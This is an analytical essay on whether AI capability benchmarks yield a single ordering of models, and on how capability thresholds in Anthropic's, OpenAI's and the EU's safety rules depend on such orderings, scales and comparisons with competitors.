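The three-factor result is the weakest evidence here. The analysis used only 29 models for 27 tasks, and the three factors fitted the data poorly. One factor came mainly from tests of next-word prediction, which newer benchmark collections usually leave out. The *ADELE technical blog* cites the conflict between Burnell's result and Ilić's as an example of what happens when studies don't meet the conditions for this kind of analysis, such as a collection of tests that covers all the relevant abilities.

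The choice of benchmarks matters for the later studies too. Krakauer's five are popular tests of mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge. When Epoch AI analysed a wider collection, including computer use, video and games, the first component explained only about half the variance. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a visual pattern test based on Raven's matrices, a standard measure of human reasoning. Scores on this test had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on ordinary benchmarks, though ten models are too few for a precise estimate.

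A large first factor can also coexist with smaller real ones. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, but up to three factors are larger than random data would produce.

Krakauer looked for further structure by removing the first component and checking which benchmarks still moved together. MATH still moved with GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, still moved with HumanEval, a programming test. The correlation between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond became −0.80. Krakauer reads this as a split between reasoning and executing familiar procedures.

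A single ability could also produce this split, which is a simpler explanation. Removing a component that weights five benchmarks almost equally forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25, even if only noise is left, and the observed average was −0.24. The two pairs also differ in difficulty, so as models improve, scores on the easier pair rise first and then level off, while scores on the harder pair rise later.

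### A second dimension that separates Claude models

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and finds a second component that is only borderline significant. This component gives positive weights to tests of computer use, office work and the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all Claude models from Anthropic. The five that score lowest are all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 last.

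Separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering provide further evidence. They keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index but estimate a model's capability only from benchmarks in one domain (Epoch AI, *Domain-specific ECI*). A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does better at mathematics than its general score suggests. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude have scored higher in software engineering than on the general index, and recent models still do. Claude's weakness in mathematics may be disappearing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general scores.

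These differences are small compared with the gap between a model from 2023 and one from 2026, but they can determine the order of two models released in the same month. If a Claude model and a rival have the same ECI, an evaluator should expect the Claude model to lead in software engineering. The index doesn't capture this lead, because models with the same ECI have the same predicted score on every benchmark.

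Epoch AI also describes two possible reasons one dimension explains so much. In a "deep" world, raising a single underlying ability improves performance on tasks that seem unrelated. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI counts the Claude dimension as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

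In a deep world, a model with a low index score is unlikely to excel at a dangerous task, but in a contingent world, a developer could train a model for that task without raising its index score much. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may receive low scores despite being very capable in their own field. The general index also contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a separate index for that field.

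### Models of similar strength

Correlations between benchmarks are higher when the sample mixes weak and strong models. Suppose a model's score on each benchmark is the sum of a general ability and a skill specific to that benchmark, and the specific skills have a standard deviation of one unit. The correlation r between two benchmarks then rises as general ability varies more across the sample. If scores follow a normal distribution, the probability that two randomly chosen models swap order from one benchmark to the other is arccos(r)/π.

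| Standard deviation of general ability | Correlation between two benchmarks | Pairs of models that change places |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 0.90 | 14% |
| 1 unit | 0.50 | 33% |
| half a unit | 0.20 | 44% |

The specific skills are the same in every row, and only the models change, from a sample that spans many generations to a group of close competitors. Statisticians call the resulting drop in correlation "restriction of range". A first factor can therefore explain 90% of the variance among models of very different strength even when reversals are frequent among the leading models.

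Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations. One of its score sources covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models so far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. By the formula above, with a small adjustment for rank correlations, two randomly chosen models would rank in opposite orders on the two benchmarks about 23% of the time. For benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, the correlation was 0.68, which implies about 25%. Both samples span a wide range of models, so leading models probably reverse order more often.

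Krakauer tried two corrections for range. One removed each benchmark's upward trend over time, which lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. That is still a strong general factor, but the correction doesn't remove the differences between large and small models released at the same time.

The other approach was to analyse models from each period separately, using four benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four later ones. Krakauer interprets the decline as a sign that models are specialising. But four models with unrelated scores would produce a first component of about 60% on average, so the 64% figure is not very informative. The newest models were also close to the maximum score on some of these benchmarks, so the differences between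 their scores there are mostly noise.

The ECI formula shows how large a lead has to be before it reliably predicts which model does better on a single benchmark. Epoch AI initially assumes that, on a typical benchmark, scores near 50% scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. On a benchmark with WeirdML's slope and a difficulty midway between two models, the weaker model will then come out ahead about 39% of the time if they are 2 ECI points apart, and about 8% of the time if they are 10 points apart. At 24 points, the gap between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5, the weaker model almost never comes out ahead.

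Gaps at the top are often small. In Epoch AI's list through December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with 154.0 (90% interval 151.5 to 158.4), followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 152.9 and GPT-5.2 with 152.0 (90% interval 149.0 to 157.0). The leaders were further apart in mid-2026, when Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 161 (interval 158 to 169) and Claude Opus 4.7 a score of 156 (interval 153 to 164).

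Models' intervals can overlap even when their order is clear, because each interval describes a model's position relative to two fixed models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If the true scale is more stretched above GPT-5 than estimated, all the newer models move up together and keep their order. The intervals measure uncertainty about one overall number, so even narrow ones don't show that the order holds in every domain.

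Game results can test the index on tasks it doesn't include. Seven of the models that played chess, poker and Werewolf on Game Arena also have an ECI score in the 2025 list. Of the 21 pairs they form, the index order matches the game results for 18 in chess and 20 in Werewolf, but only 11 in poker, which is about what chance would produce. Seven models are a small sample, and some may have played with different settings from those Epoch AI scored. Still, the results show that an index can predict the order of the same models well on some new tasks and poorly on others.

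### Order and scale

An index can rank models correctly even if the distances between its scores mean little. Suppose the best model scores 120 in one year, 130 the next and 150 the year after. The yearly gain rises from 10 points to 20, so the pace of progress seems to have doubled. Another scale could rank the models in the same order but show equal or shrinking gains.

| Scale | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Second gain divided by first |
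|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index score | 120 | 130 | 150 | 2 |
| Task length, doubling every 5 index points | 10 minutes | 40 minutes | 640 minutes | 20 |
| Position from the bottom | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The second row resembles a real conversion. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points on the ECI corresponded to roughly one doubling of this horizon when the index launched. All three scales put models in the same order, but a claim that progress has doubled is true only on the first. A safety rule that applies when progress doubles therefore needs a justified scale as well as an ordering.

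Epoch AI says the ECI scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this. It accepts that benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but argues that the distances on the index come from the S-shaped curve in the formula, which Epoch AI chose by convention.

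With the ECI's logistic curve, raising a benchmark score from 50% to 99% counts as 4.6 times as large a capability gain as raising it from 27% to 50%. With the complementary log-log, another standard but asymmetrical curve, it counts as 2.4 times as large. Both curves put the scores in the same order. If each benchmark could have a curve of its own shape, the data would fix only the order of the models, not the distances between them.

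Time horizons have a natural unit, but the essay argues that they don't settle how large a difference in capability is either. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 one of 719. In minutes, the increase was larger than all earlier progress combined, but it was 1.3 doublings, compared with about 8 between a one-minute horizon and Opus 4.5. The measurements don't determine which description is right for capability, although both put Opus 4.6 ahead.

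The dispute affects a prominent claim about the pace of AI. Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster in October of that year. Epoch AI links the change to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The essay offers another explanation. Many of the benchmarks added from 2024 onwards test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of those models. If the models improved mainly in these areas, an index with more such benchmarks could show a general acceleration that did not happen.

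The essay's evidence is suggestive. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, as this explanation would predict. Epoch AI also looked for the acceleration in other measures and found it in a subset of mathematics benchmarks and in METR's time horizons, but not in WeirdML, a single benchmark whose content did not change in this way. The agreement between the ECI and time horizons is weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it would normally be, because METR's measure also joins a set of short, simple software tasks to a set of longer ones. Its trend steepens close to the point where models move from the first set to the second. The essay calls its explanation "far from conclusive", and a real acceleration in 2024 would fit most of the same data.

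## Which threshold rules depend on an ordering of models

A critic could turn the limits of capability indexes into an argument against capability thresholds:

1. A capability threshold presupposes an ordering of models by capability.
2. No single ordering of models by capability exists.
3. Capability thresholds are therefore ill-defined.

Every choice of weights gives an ordering of models, so the claim that no single ordering exists needs qualifying. A developer can choose a weighted index and write it into a policy as a definite rule. Even if every threshold did depend on an ordering, the argument from intransitivity would show only that thresholds rest on a choice of weights that other people could dispute.

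The claim that thresholds presuppose an ordering is weaker still, because "capability" means different things in the two premises. A threshold for one ability requires at most an ordering of models by that ability, but the evidence of cycles and reversals mostly concerns capability across many tasks. The argument therefore applies only to rules that refer to capability as a whole or that compare one model with another. Safety policies and laws contain both kinds of rule, so whether the argument applies depends on how each rule is worded.

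### Thresholds for one ability

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. One of its thresholds is the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. To apply it, an evaluator has to find out what one model enables such people to do. This doesn't require comparing the model with any other, so a cycle in chess results or votes doesn't affect whether it meets the threshold.

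A rule of this kind is consistent as long as any model that matches or beats a passing model at every relevant step also passes. The rule doesn't have to rank two models with different strengths.

The relevant ability may have several parts. Another of Anthropic's thresholds, for novel weapons, concerns a model that could replace a scarce specialist at every stage, from designing a chemical or biological agent to spreading it. Suppose one model is excellent at design and poor at dissemination, and another is the reverse. The two are incomparable, but neither can do the whole job, so neither reaches the threshold. The definition may miss a team that uses both models together.

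This threshold compares the model with a fixed baseline. The model must enable a team to do what would "otherwise" require recruiting a world-leading specialist, and according to a footnote, "otherwise" can mean a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without that footnote, a developer could compare the new model with the best rival already available, and a model that added little to what its rivals offered would never cross the threshold, however dangerous it was.

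Some thresholds depend on how a model is used as well as on its abilities. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. The same model could meet this threshold inside an AI company but not as a customer-service assistant, so no ranking of models could represent it.

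The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels, High and Critical, for each field it tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented new ones. Critical is above High within a field, but if one model is High only in biology and another only in cybersecurity, each needs the safeguards for its own field, and nobody has to decide which is more capable. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which reports the model's safety testing, rates each field separately. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also defines its "critical capability levels" separately for each field.

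A threshold can still depend on an ordering of tasks because of how it is tested. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, had two thresholds for AI research, the lower being the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic could rule out both by showing that a model had not reached an easier checkpoint, the ability to carry out a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. This assumes that any model able to do a researcher's job can also do those tasks. The assumption is reasonable here, since the job consists largely of such tasks, but a system that can do a harder task can't always do an easier one. KataGo could beat any professional at Go while misjudging ring-shaped groups that amateurs judge correctly, so an evaluator who used those groups as the easier test would have concluded that KataGo was a weak player.

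Anthropic's policy has moved away from a single scale of levels. The 2023 version used "AI Safety Levels" for both safeguards and models. In October 2024 the company reserved the term for safeguards, so that it could match them to specific abilities instead of broad categories of model. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before reaching it, saying that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

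### "Significantly more capable" than all analysed models

Anthropic's policy also has a rule that depends on how one model compares with others. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report covering all its publicly deployed models. It has also committed to publish a separate analysis between reports whenever it deploys a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already publicly analysed. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment and automated research.

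The policy defines neither "significantly" nor "more capable", so the result depends on how Anthropic interprets them. If "more capable" means dominance, one lower score on a relevant task is enough to prevent an analysis. If it means a higher index score, any two models can be compared, but a large gain in one dangerous field may barely change the index.

If "more capable" means winning on most tasks, a cycle can prevent the clause from applying. Suppose that, of the three imaginary models, Anthropic has analysed B and C before it releases A. A beats B but loses to C, so it isn't more capable than all analysed models, even though it is the best of the three at the dangerous task. The same happens in any order of release, because the last model always loses to one of the other two.

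Under dominance, the word "all" also makes the clause harder to trigger as the list of analysed models grows. If one old model is still the best at a single task, no later release can trigger the clause, however much better it is at everything else. An index avoids this because only the highest earlier score counts.

Anthropic words the parallel clause for internal models differently. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in use inside the company could pose risks that "significantly exceed" those of all analysed models. Only risks from misalignment and automated research count. The clause compares models by risk rather than general capability, and a case from the August 2026 Risk Report suggests why that is better. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an internal system called Model 2 was only 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability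 index, equivalent to about a month of progress. But it made a big jump on a test of whether a model can substitute for the company's own researchers, on which an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had scored 54.8%. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic didn't bother to give Model 2 a range of general skills because it was built for internal use. A rule based on the index would have treated Model 2 as barely new, despite a jump that a rule based on automated research risks could take into account.

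Earlier versions of the policy were more exact. Under version 2.2, a new model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. Anthropic gave the phrase two alternative definitions:

- The model did better on automated tests in risk-relevant fields by an amount equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms.
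- Six months of fine-tuning and other improvements in drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated.

Anthropic used calendar time in the second definition because it had no metric for the effect of those improvements. A model that met neither definition needed no further testing unless Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer ordered an assessment.

Effective compute and elapsed time are both single numbers, so this test could not produce cycles or incomparable models. It also measured each gap from the last model that Anthropic had fully assessed, not from the last release, so a series of small steps could not add up unnoticed. But a single number can miss a gain in one dangerous skill. A model fine-tuned for laboratory work might improve greatly at that work while its effective compute hardly changed, and only the six-month rule would then catch it. The present wording allows more judgment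 but gives outsiders less to check.

### Double the rate of progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated research refers to capability as a whole. The company will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. Acceleration counts as dramatic if Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in "aggregate capabilities", and automating research is plausibly a substantial cause. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest rate it has seen without such contributions over at least three generations of models.

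The policy doesn't specify a measure of aggregate capabilities, but the published evidence uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores aren't directly comparable with those of the public index. To detect acceleration, the analyst fits one line to the scores before a break in time and another to the scores after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. If scores rose 12 points a year before the break and 24 points a year after it, the ratio is 2.

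In November 2026, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff based this on eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) give the main figures.

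| Basis of the estimate | Progress relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| AECI scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. It offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The choice of Anthropic models also affects the estimate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 when METR added recent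 internal models.

These figures are only part of METR's case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the redacted evidence supports a figure of 2 better than the index does.

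Anthropic's position changed within three months. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true value might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing independently and had not seen the redacted evidence, concluded from the public text that the company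 had already met the threshold for dramatic acceleration (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. According to the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company reached this conclusion from its general pace of improvement and the abilities it expected later models to have, not from observations of the models it already had. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, put that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. Zinner points out that both statements can be true because the system card concerns a single model, while the filing concerns the expected course of the company's research.

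The estimated ratio in this episode, 1.97, was so close to the cutoff of 2 that, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, it was unclear whether the true ratio was above or below the cutoff. Intransitivity played no part, because AECI is a single index and nobody disputed the order of Anthropic's models.

However, the threshold needs a scale as well as an ordering, as does any rule about doubled progress. Anthropic defines doubled progress as one year's progress equal to two years' progress at the old rate. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain, so doubled progress would mean a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. To apply this definition, the company has to compare its actual model with the one that two years at the old rate would have produced. Nobody can observe that second model, so the company has to predict it, which requires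 a scale.

In the earlier example, task lengths grew from 10 minutes to 40 in one year and to 640 in the next. If the old trend was a fourfold increase each year, two more years would have taken task lengths from 40 minutes to 160 and then 640, so progress has exactly doubled. If it was an extra 30 minutes each year, two more years would have taken them to only 100 minutes, so progress has far more than doubled. Both trends fit the first year equally well. A longer record would help to choose between them, which may be one reason the policy requires a baseline of at least three model generations.

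Doubled progress is also much more demanding than doubled productivity, because progress depends on more than researchers' work. Other inputs, such as computing power for training and experiments, may not grow any faster. Cotra estimates that doubling progress in overall capability would require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally to those improvements, the rate of improvement rises only with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. She raises the estimate to about ten times because each further improvement is harder to find, but calls it very uncertain.

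The acceleration test describes a company's pace, so Anthropic can meet it without any particular model having reached a set level of capability. But the policy uses the same threshold to classify models. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and a heavily redacted Risk Report that covers such a model must go to an outside reviewer. If the company has met the threshold because of what it expects from future models, the definition doesn't determine which existing model, if any, is highly capable. The part of the threshold about replacing research staff doesn't have this problem, because evaluators can apply it to one model at a time.

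### The EU's test for similarly safe models

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025, is part of a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 2 eases a developer's duties if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, meaning one that has already passed assessment. Among other things, the developer no longer has to arrange independent external evaluations for the risk in question.

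A safe reference model must normally have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office must have received the developer's report on it. A model that was on the market before the chapter appeared can also qualify. The developer must also know the reference model well enough to compare it with the new one. Under the code, a developer's own models are assumed to meet this requirement, but a competitor's model meets it only if the developer has all the information required for a full assessment, including the model's parameters. In practice, this rules out most comparisons with competitors' closed models.

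The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- Its scores on relevant benchmarks, both for general capabilities and for those specific to the risk, are all no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error.
- The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards, and has no other reason, that would suggest a material increase in risk.

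The condition on scores requires the reference model to match or beat the new one on every benchmark, which is close to requiring that it dominate the new model. This needs no weights or overall ranking. A cycle in majority comparisons can't satisfy the condition, because winning on most benchmarks isn't enough. The code does let developers disregard minor capability gains that don't materially increase risk, so applying the rule takes some judgment.

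The requirement for a full assessment also prevents a chain of inferences. In the earlier example, evaluators who had tested only B cleared C and then A, the dangerous model. Under the EU test, C would not qualify, because it scores higher than B on task 3. Even if C had qualified and skipped part of the assessment, it ordinarily could not serve as the reference model for A. Without this restriction, small allowed gains could add up over several releases, as they can with models that are each "about equal" to the next.

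A reference model can lose its status, for example if new evidence suggests that its risks are unacceptable. The developer then has six months to find another reference model for the new model or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

### Opposite defaults for incomparable models

Anthropic's clause and the EU test treat incomparable models in opposite ways. Suppose a developer has fully assessed one model and published the analysis. It now releases another model with these scores, where higher means more capable.

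| | Biological weapons | AI research | General benchmarks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed model | 60 | 60 | 70 | 63.3 |
| New model | 45 | 80 | 70 | 65 |

The new model is much better than the assessed model at AI research but worse at biology, so it doesn't dominate, and its average lead of 1.7 points is hardly significant. Anthropic's clause therefore requires no extra analysis, whether "more capable" means dominant or significantly better on average. If it meant better in any field relevant to a listed risk, the 20-point gain in AI research would trigger the requirement.

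The EU test applies to one risk at a time. Assume the score for AI research is relevant to loss of control, which includes AI systems autonomously improving other AI systems. The new model then fails the test for that risk, and full duties apply. For biological weapons, the two relevant scores are 45 against 60 and 70 against 70, so the model can qualify for lighter duties if it also meets the other two conditions.

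The test counts general benchmarks for every risk, which makes it stricter than it may look. If the new model scored 75 on general benchmarks, it would no longer meet the condition for biological weapons either, even though its biology score is 15 points lower. The developer would have to show that the general gain was minor and made no material difference to the risk.

The defaults differ because a positive finding triggers an obligation under one rule and an exemption under the other. Anthropic must produce an analysis if it finds that the new model is significantly more capable than all the others. A developer under the EU code is exempt if it finds that the new model is no more capable than one reference model. If models had a complete order, there were no margins, and there was only one earlier model, one of the two findings would always hold and the rules would agree. When models are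 incomparable, neither finding holds, so Anthropic has nothing further to do under its clause, while a developer under the EU code must meet the full requirements.

Margins create a smaller gap of the same kind even when the order of the models is clear. If a new model gains 3 points on every test, the gain may be too small to make it "significantly" more capable but too large to count as negligible. Incomparability makes the gap much wider, because more testing cannot close it. If the benchmarks were chess, poker and Werewolf, more than half the pairs of models that played all three games would fall in the gap.

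A new flagship model will rarely qualify for the EU exemption, because it usually improves on its predecessor somewhere. The exemption suits smaller and cheaper versions of an existing model that score lower on everything. This seems sensible, because wrongly granting the exemption could let a dangerous ability go without outside testing, while wrongly refusing it makes the developer do an unnecessary assessment.

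The main problem with Anthropic's default is delay, since the next Risk Report has to cover every publicly deployed model, whatever its rank. Reports can be six months apart, and each describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. A model released just after that date could go about seven months without a full analysis, unless Anthropic analyses its risks in a system card or publishes something voluntarily. The simplest fix would be to apply the clause to each listed risk separately, as the company already nearly does for internal models.

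### The most advanced models

The AI Act also relies on a comparison between models. Its heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, a concept the Act ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. When the code appeared, the chairs who led the drafting of the European Commission chapter gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples.

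The phrase "the most advanced" works well enough when a few models lead in every field. If the leaders have different strengths, no single model is best, and "match or exceed" becomes ambiguous. A model might have to match one of the leaders in every field, in which case the rule could miss a specialised system with a dangerous skill. Or it might have to match the best performance in just one field, in which case a small model trained only for mathematics could qualify. Restricting the comparison to fields that bear on a systemic risk would avoid both results.

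The result of comparing a model with the frontier can also change as the frontier advances. A model that is among the most advanced today may not be in two years, although it will be just as able to help someone build a weapon. Newer models could reduce that danger if they led to better defences, but they wouldn't do so automatically. A threshold for one ability avoids this problem because newer models don't change what the older model can do.

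The Act supplements the comparison with a compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Ranking models by training compute cannot produce cycles, and a developer knows the figure before any evaluation starts. But compute is only a rough guide to ability, so a developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

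The compute threshold has become a poorer measure of the idea it was meant to capture. The chairs wrote the chapter on the assumption that about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it, and warned of estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, give developers a quick way to contest the presumption, consider thresholds based on capability, or announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. Raising the compute threshold would keep the group small, but it would not change how models are ordered, since compute gives a perfect order whether the threshold is fixed or moving.

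### Comparisons with competitors

Some safety policies also make a developer's duties depend on what its competitors do. Anthropic has committed to delay development if necessary when it has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. For as long as it believed it had a significant lead, it would then have to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained before continuing. This clause depends mainly on one test rather than on an overall ranking of companies. Because "highly capable" refers to the threshold for automated research, a competitor that was ahead in chess, translation or video would not count unless it was also close to that threshold.

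Another commitment compares safeguards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can argue convincingly that they have contained catastrophic risk, it will meet or exceed their "overall risk reduction posture". Safeguards can be incomparable too, because one company may have the best protection against theft of its models while another has the best filters against misuse. The word "overall" doesn't specify how to weigh them. Anthropic promises only its best efforts to make this assessment. A narrower commitment avoids the problem by comparing one safeguard at a time. If a competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it.

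OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This condition, too, depends on whether the rival's system reaches a level of risk, not on whether it is better than OpenAI's overall. But the risk must be in the same field, because a rival's unprotected model for cyberattacks would be a poor reason to relax safeguards against biological weapons.

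The same point applies to marginal risk, the risk that one developer's model adds to what other models already impose. If Anthropic judges that AI systems pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own contribution is small, it must describe how its models' capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors'. When this argument plays a major role, the company's board and the trust that helps govern it must both approve the Risk Report. The policy also commits Anthropic to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even when its marginal contribution is limited.

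A comparison of overall capability can't support a claim of low marginal risk. Suppose a rival's model scores 70 for biological weapons, 60 for AI research and 70 on general benchmarks. Its average is 66.7, higher than the 65 for the new model in the earlier table. The new model scores 45 for biological weapons, so it may add little to that risk if people can use the rival's model as easily for that purpose. But the rival's higher average doesn't show that the new model adds little risk from AI research, where the new model scores 80 and the rival's scores 60.

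Majority comparisons would be worse, because a cycle would let every developer present its model as less dangerous than one already on the market. If three companies owned the three imaginary models and all three tasks measured dangerous abilities, the owner of A could truthfully say that C is more capable on two of the three tasks. The owner of B could say the same of A, and the owner of C could say the same of B. If the models had a consistent order, at least the company with the most capable model could not make that claim.

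## Ways to set thresholds without a single ordering

A developer or regulator can set thresholds in several ways without ranking every pair of models, and a policy could combine these methods. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) questioned 166 experts and held a public consultation. Participants generally agreed that there should be different types of threshold, each with its own purpose, but disagreed about how many.

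### A separate threshold for each dangerous ability

The simplest design lists the dangerous abilities, sets a level for each, and requires safeguards once a model reaches any of those levels. Nobody then has to rank models with different strengths. Most frontier safety policies already work roughly like this.

One drawback is a higher rate of false alarms. If each of five tests wrongly flags a harmless model 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, at least one test will flag it 23% of the time. Requiring stronger evidence on each test would reduce this, but the tests would then miss dangerous models more often.

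Someone also has to choose the levels, and few policies state them as numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave an earlier version of Anthropic's policy 25% for quantitative thresholds because only its threshold for dramatically faster AI progress included a figure. The EU's code of practice calls for clear and measurable thresholds for each systemic risk, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).

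In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to derive common minimum levels, or floors, from the thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For cyberattacks, a model reaches their lowest floor when it can complete all 32 steps needed to compromise a simulated corporate network. No model did this before 2026. Of the models released in April 2026, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

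Anterola and colleagues also estimate that a model of Mythos Preview's ability could cause about $68 billion of extra harm a year if anyone could use it. For a model that never completes the attack, the estimate is still about $50 billion, mostly from phishing and other low-skill crime. Both figures are far above their $1 billion reference point, so the estimates can't explain why safeguards should start between these two levels of ability. They describe the inputs as illustrative and base the floor on the change from no completed attacks to some.

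Parts of an ability can also improve at different speeds. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits (working attacks on software flaws), but its lead in finding the flaws was less clear. The 2026 proposal therefore tracks the two skills separately. Such splitting could continue until every task had its own threshold, but it makes sense to stop when further splitting would no longer change which safeguards apply.

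Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, set two thresholds for automated AI research on that basis. The lower threshold applies when a laboratory would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. By then, they argue, developers need to understand how their systems are trained and to detect agents that misuse computing power. The higher threshold applies when agents could quickly reach catastrophic capabilities with little computing power and little human help. At that point, they call for rapid disclosure to governments and much stronger security. Both thresholds depend on what the agents make possible, not on how they rank against other models. Clymer and colleagues present them as "communication tools, not triggers for action", and an enforceable version would need more exact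 tests.

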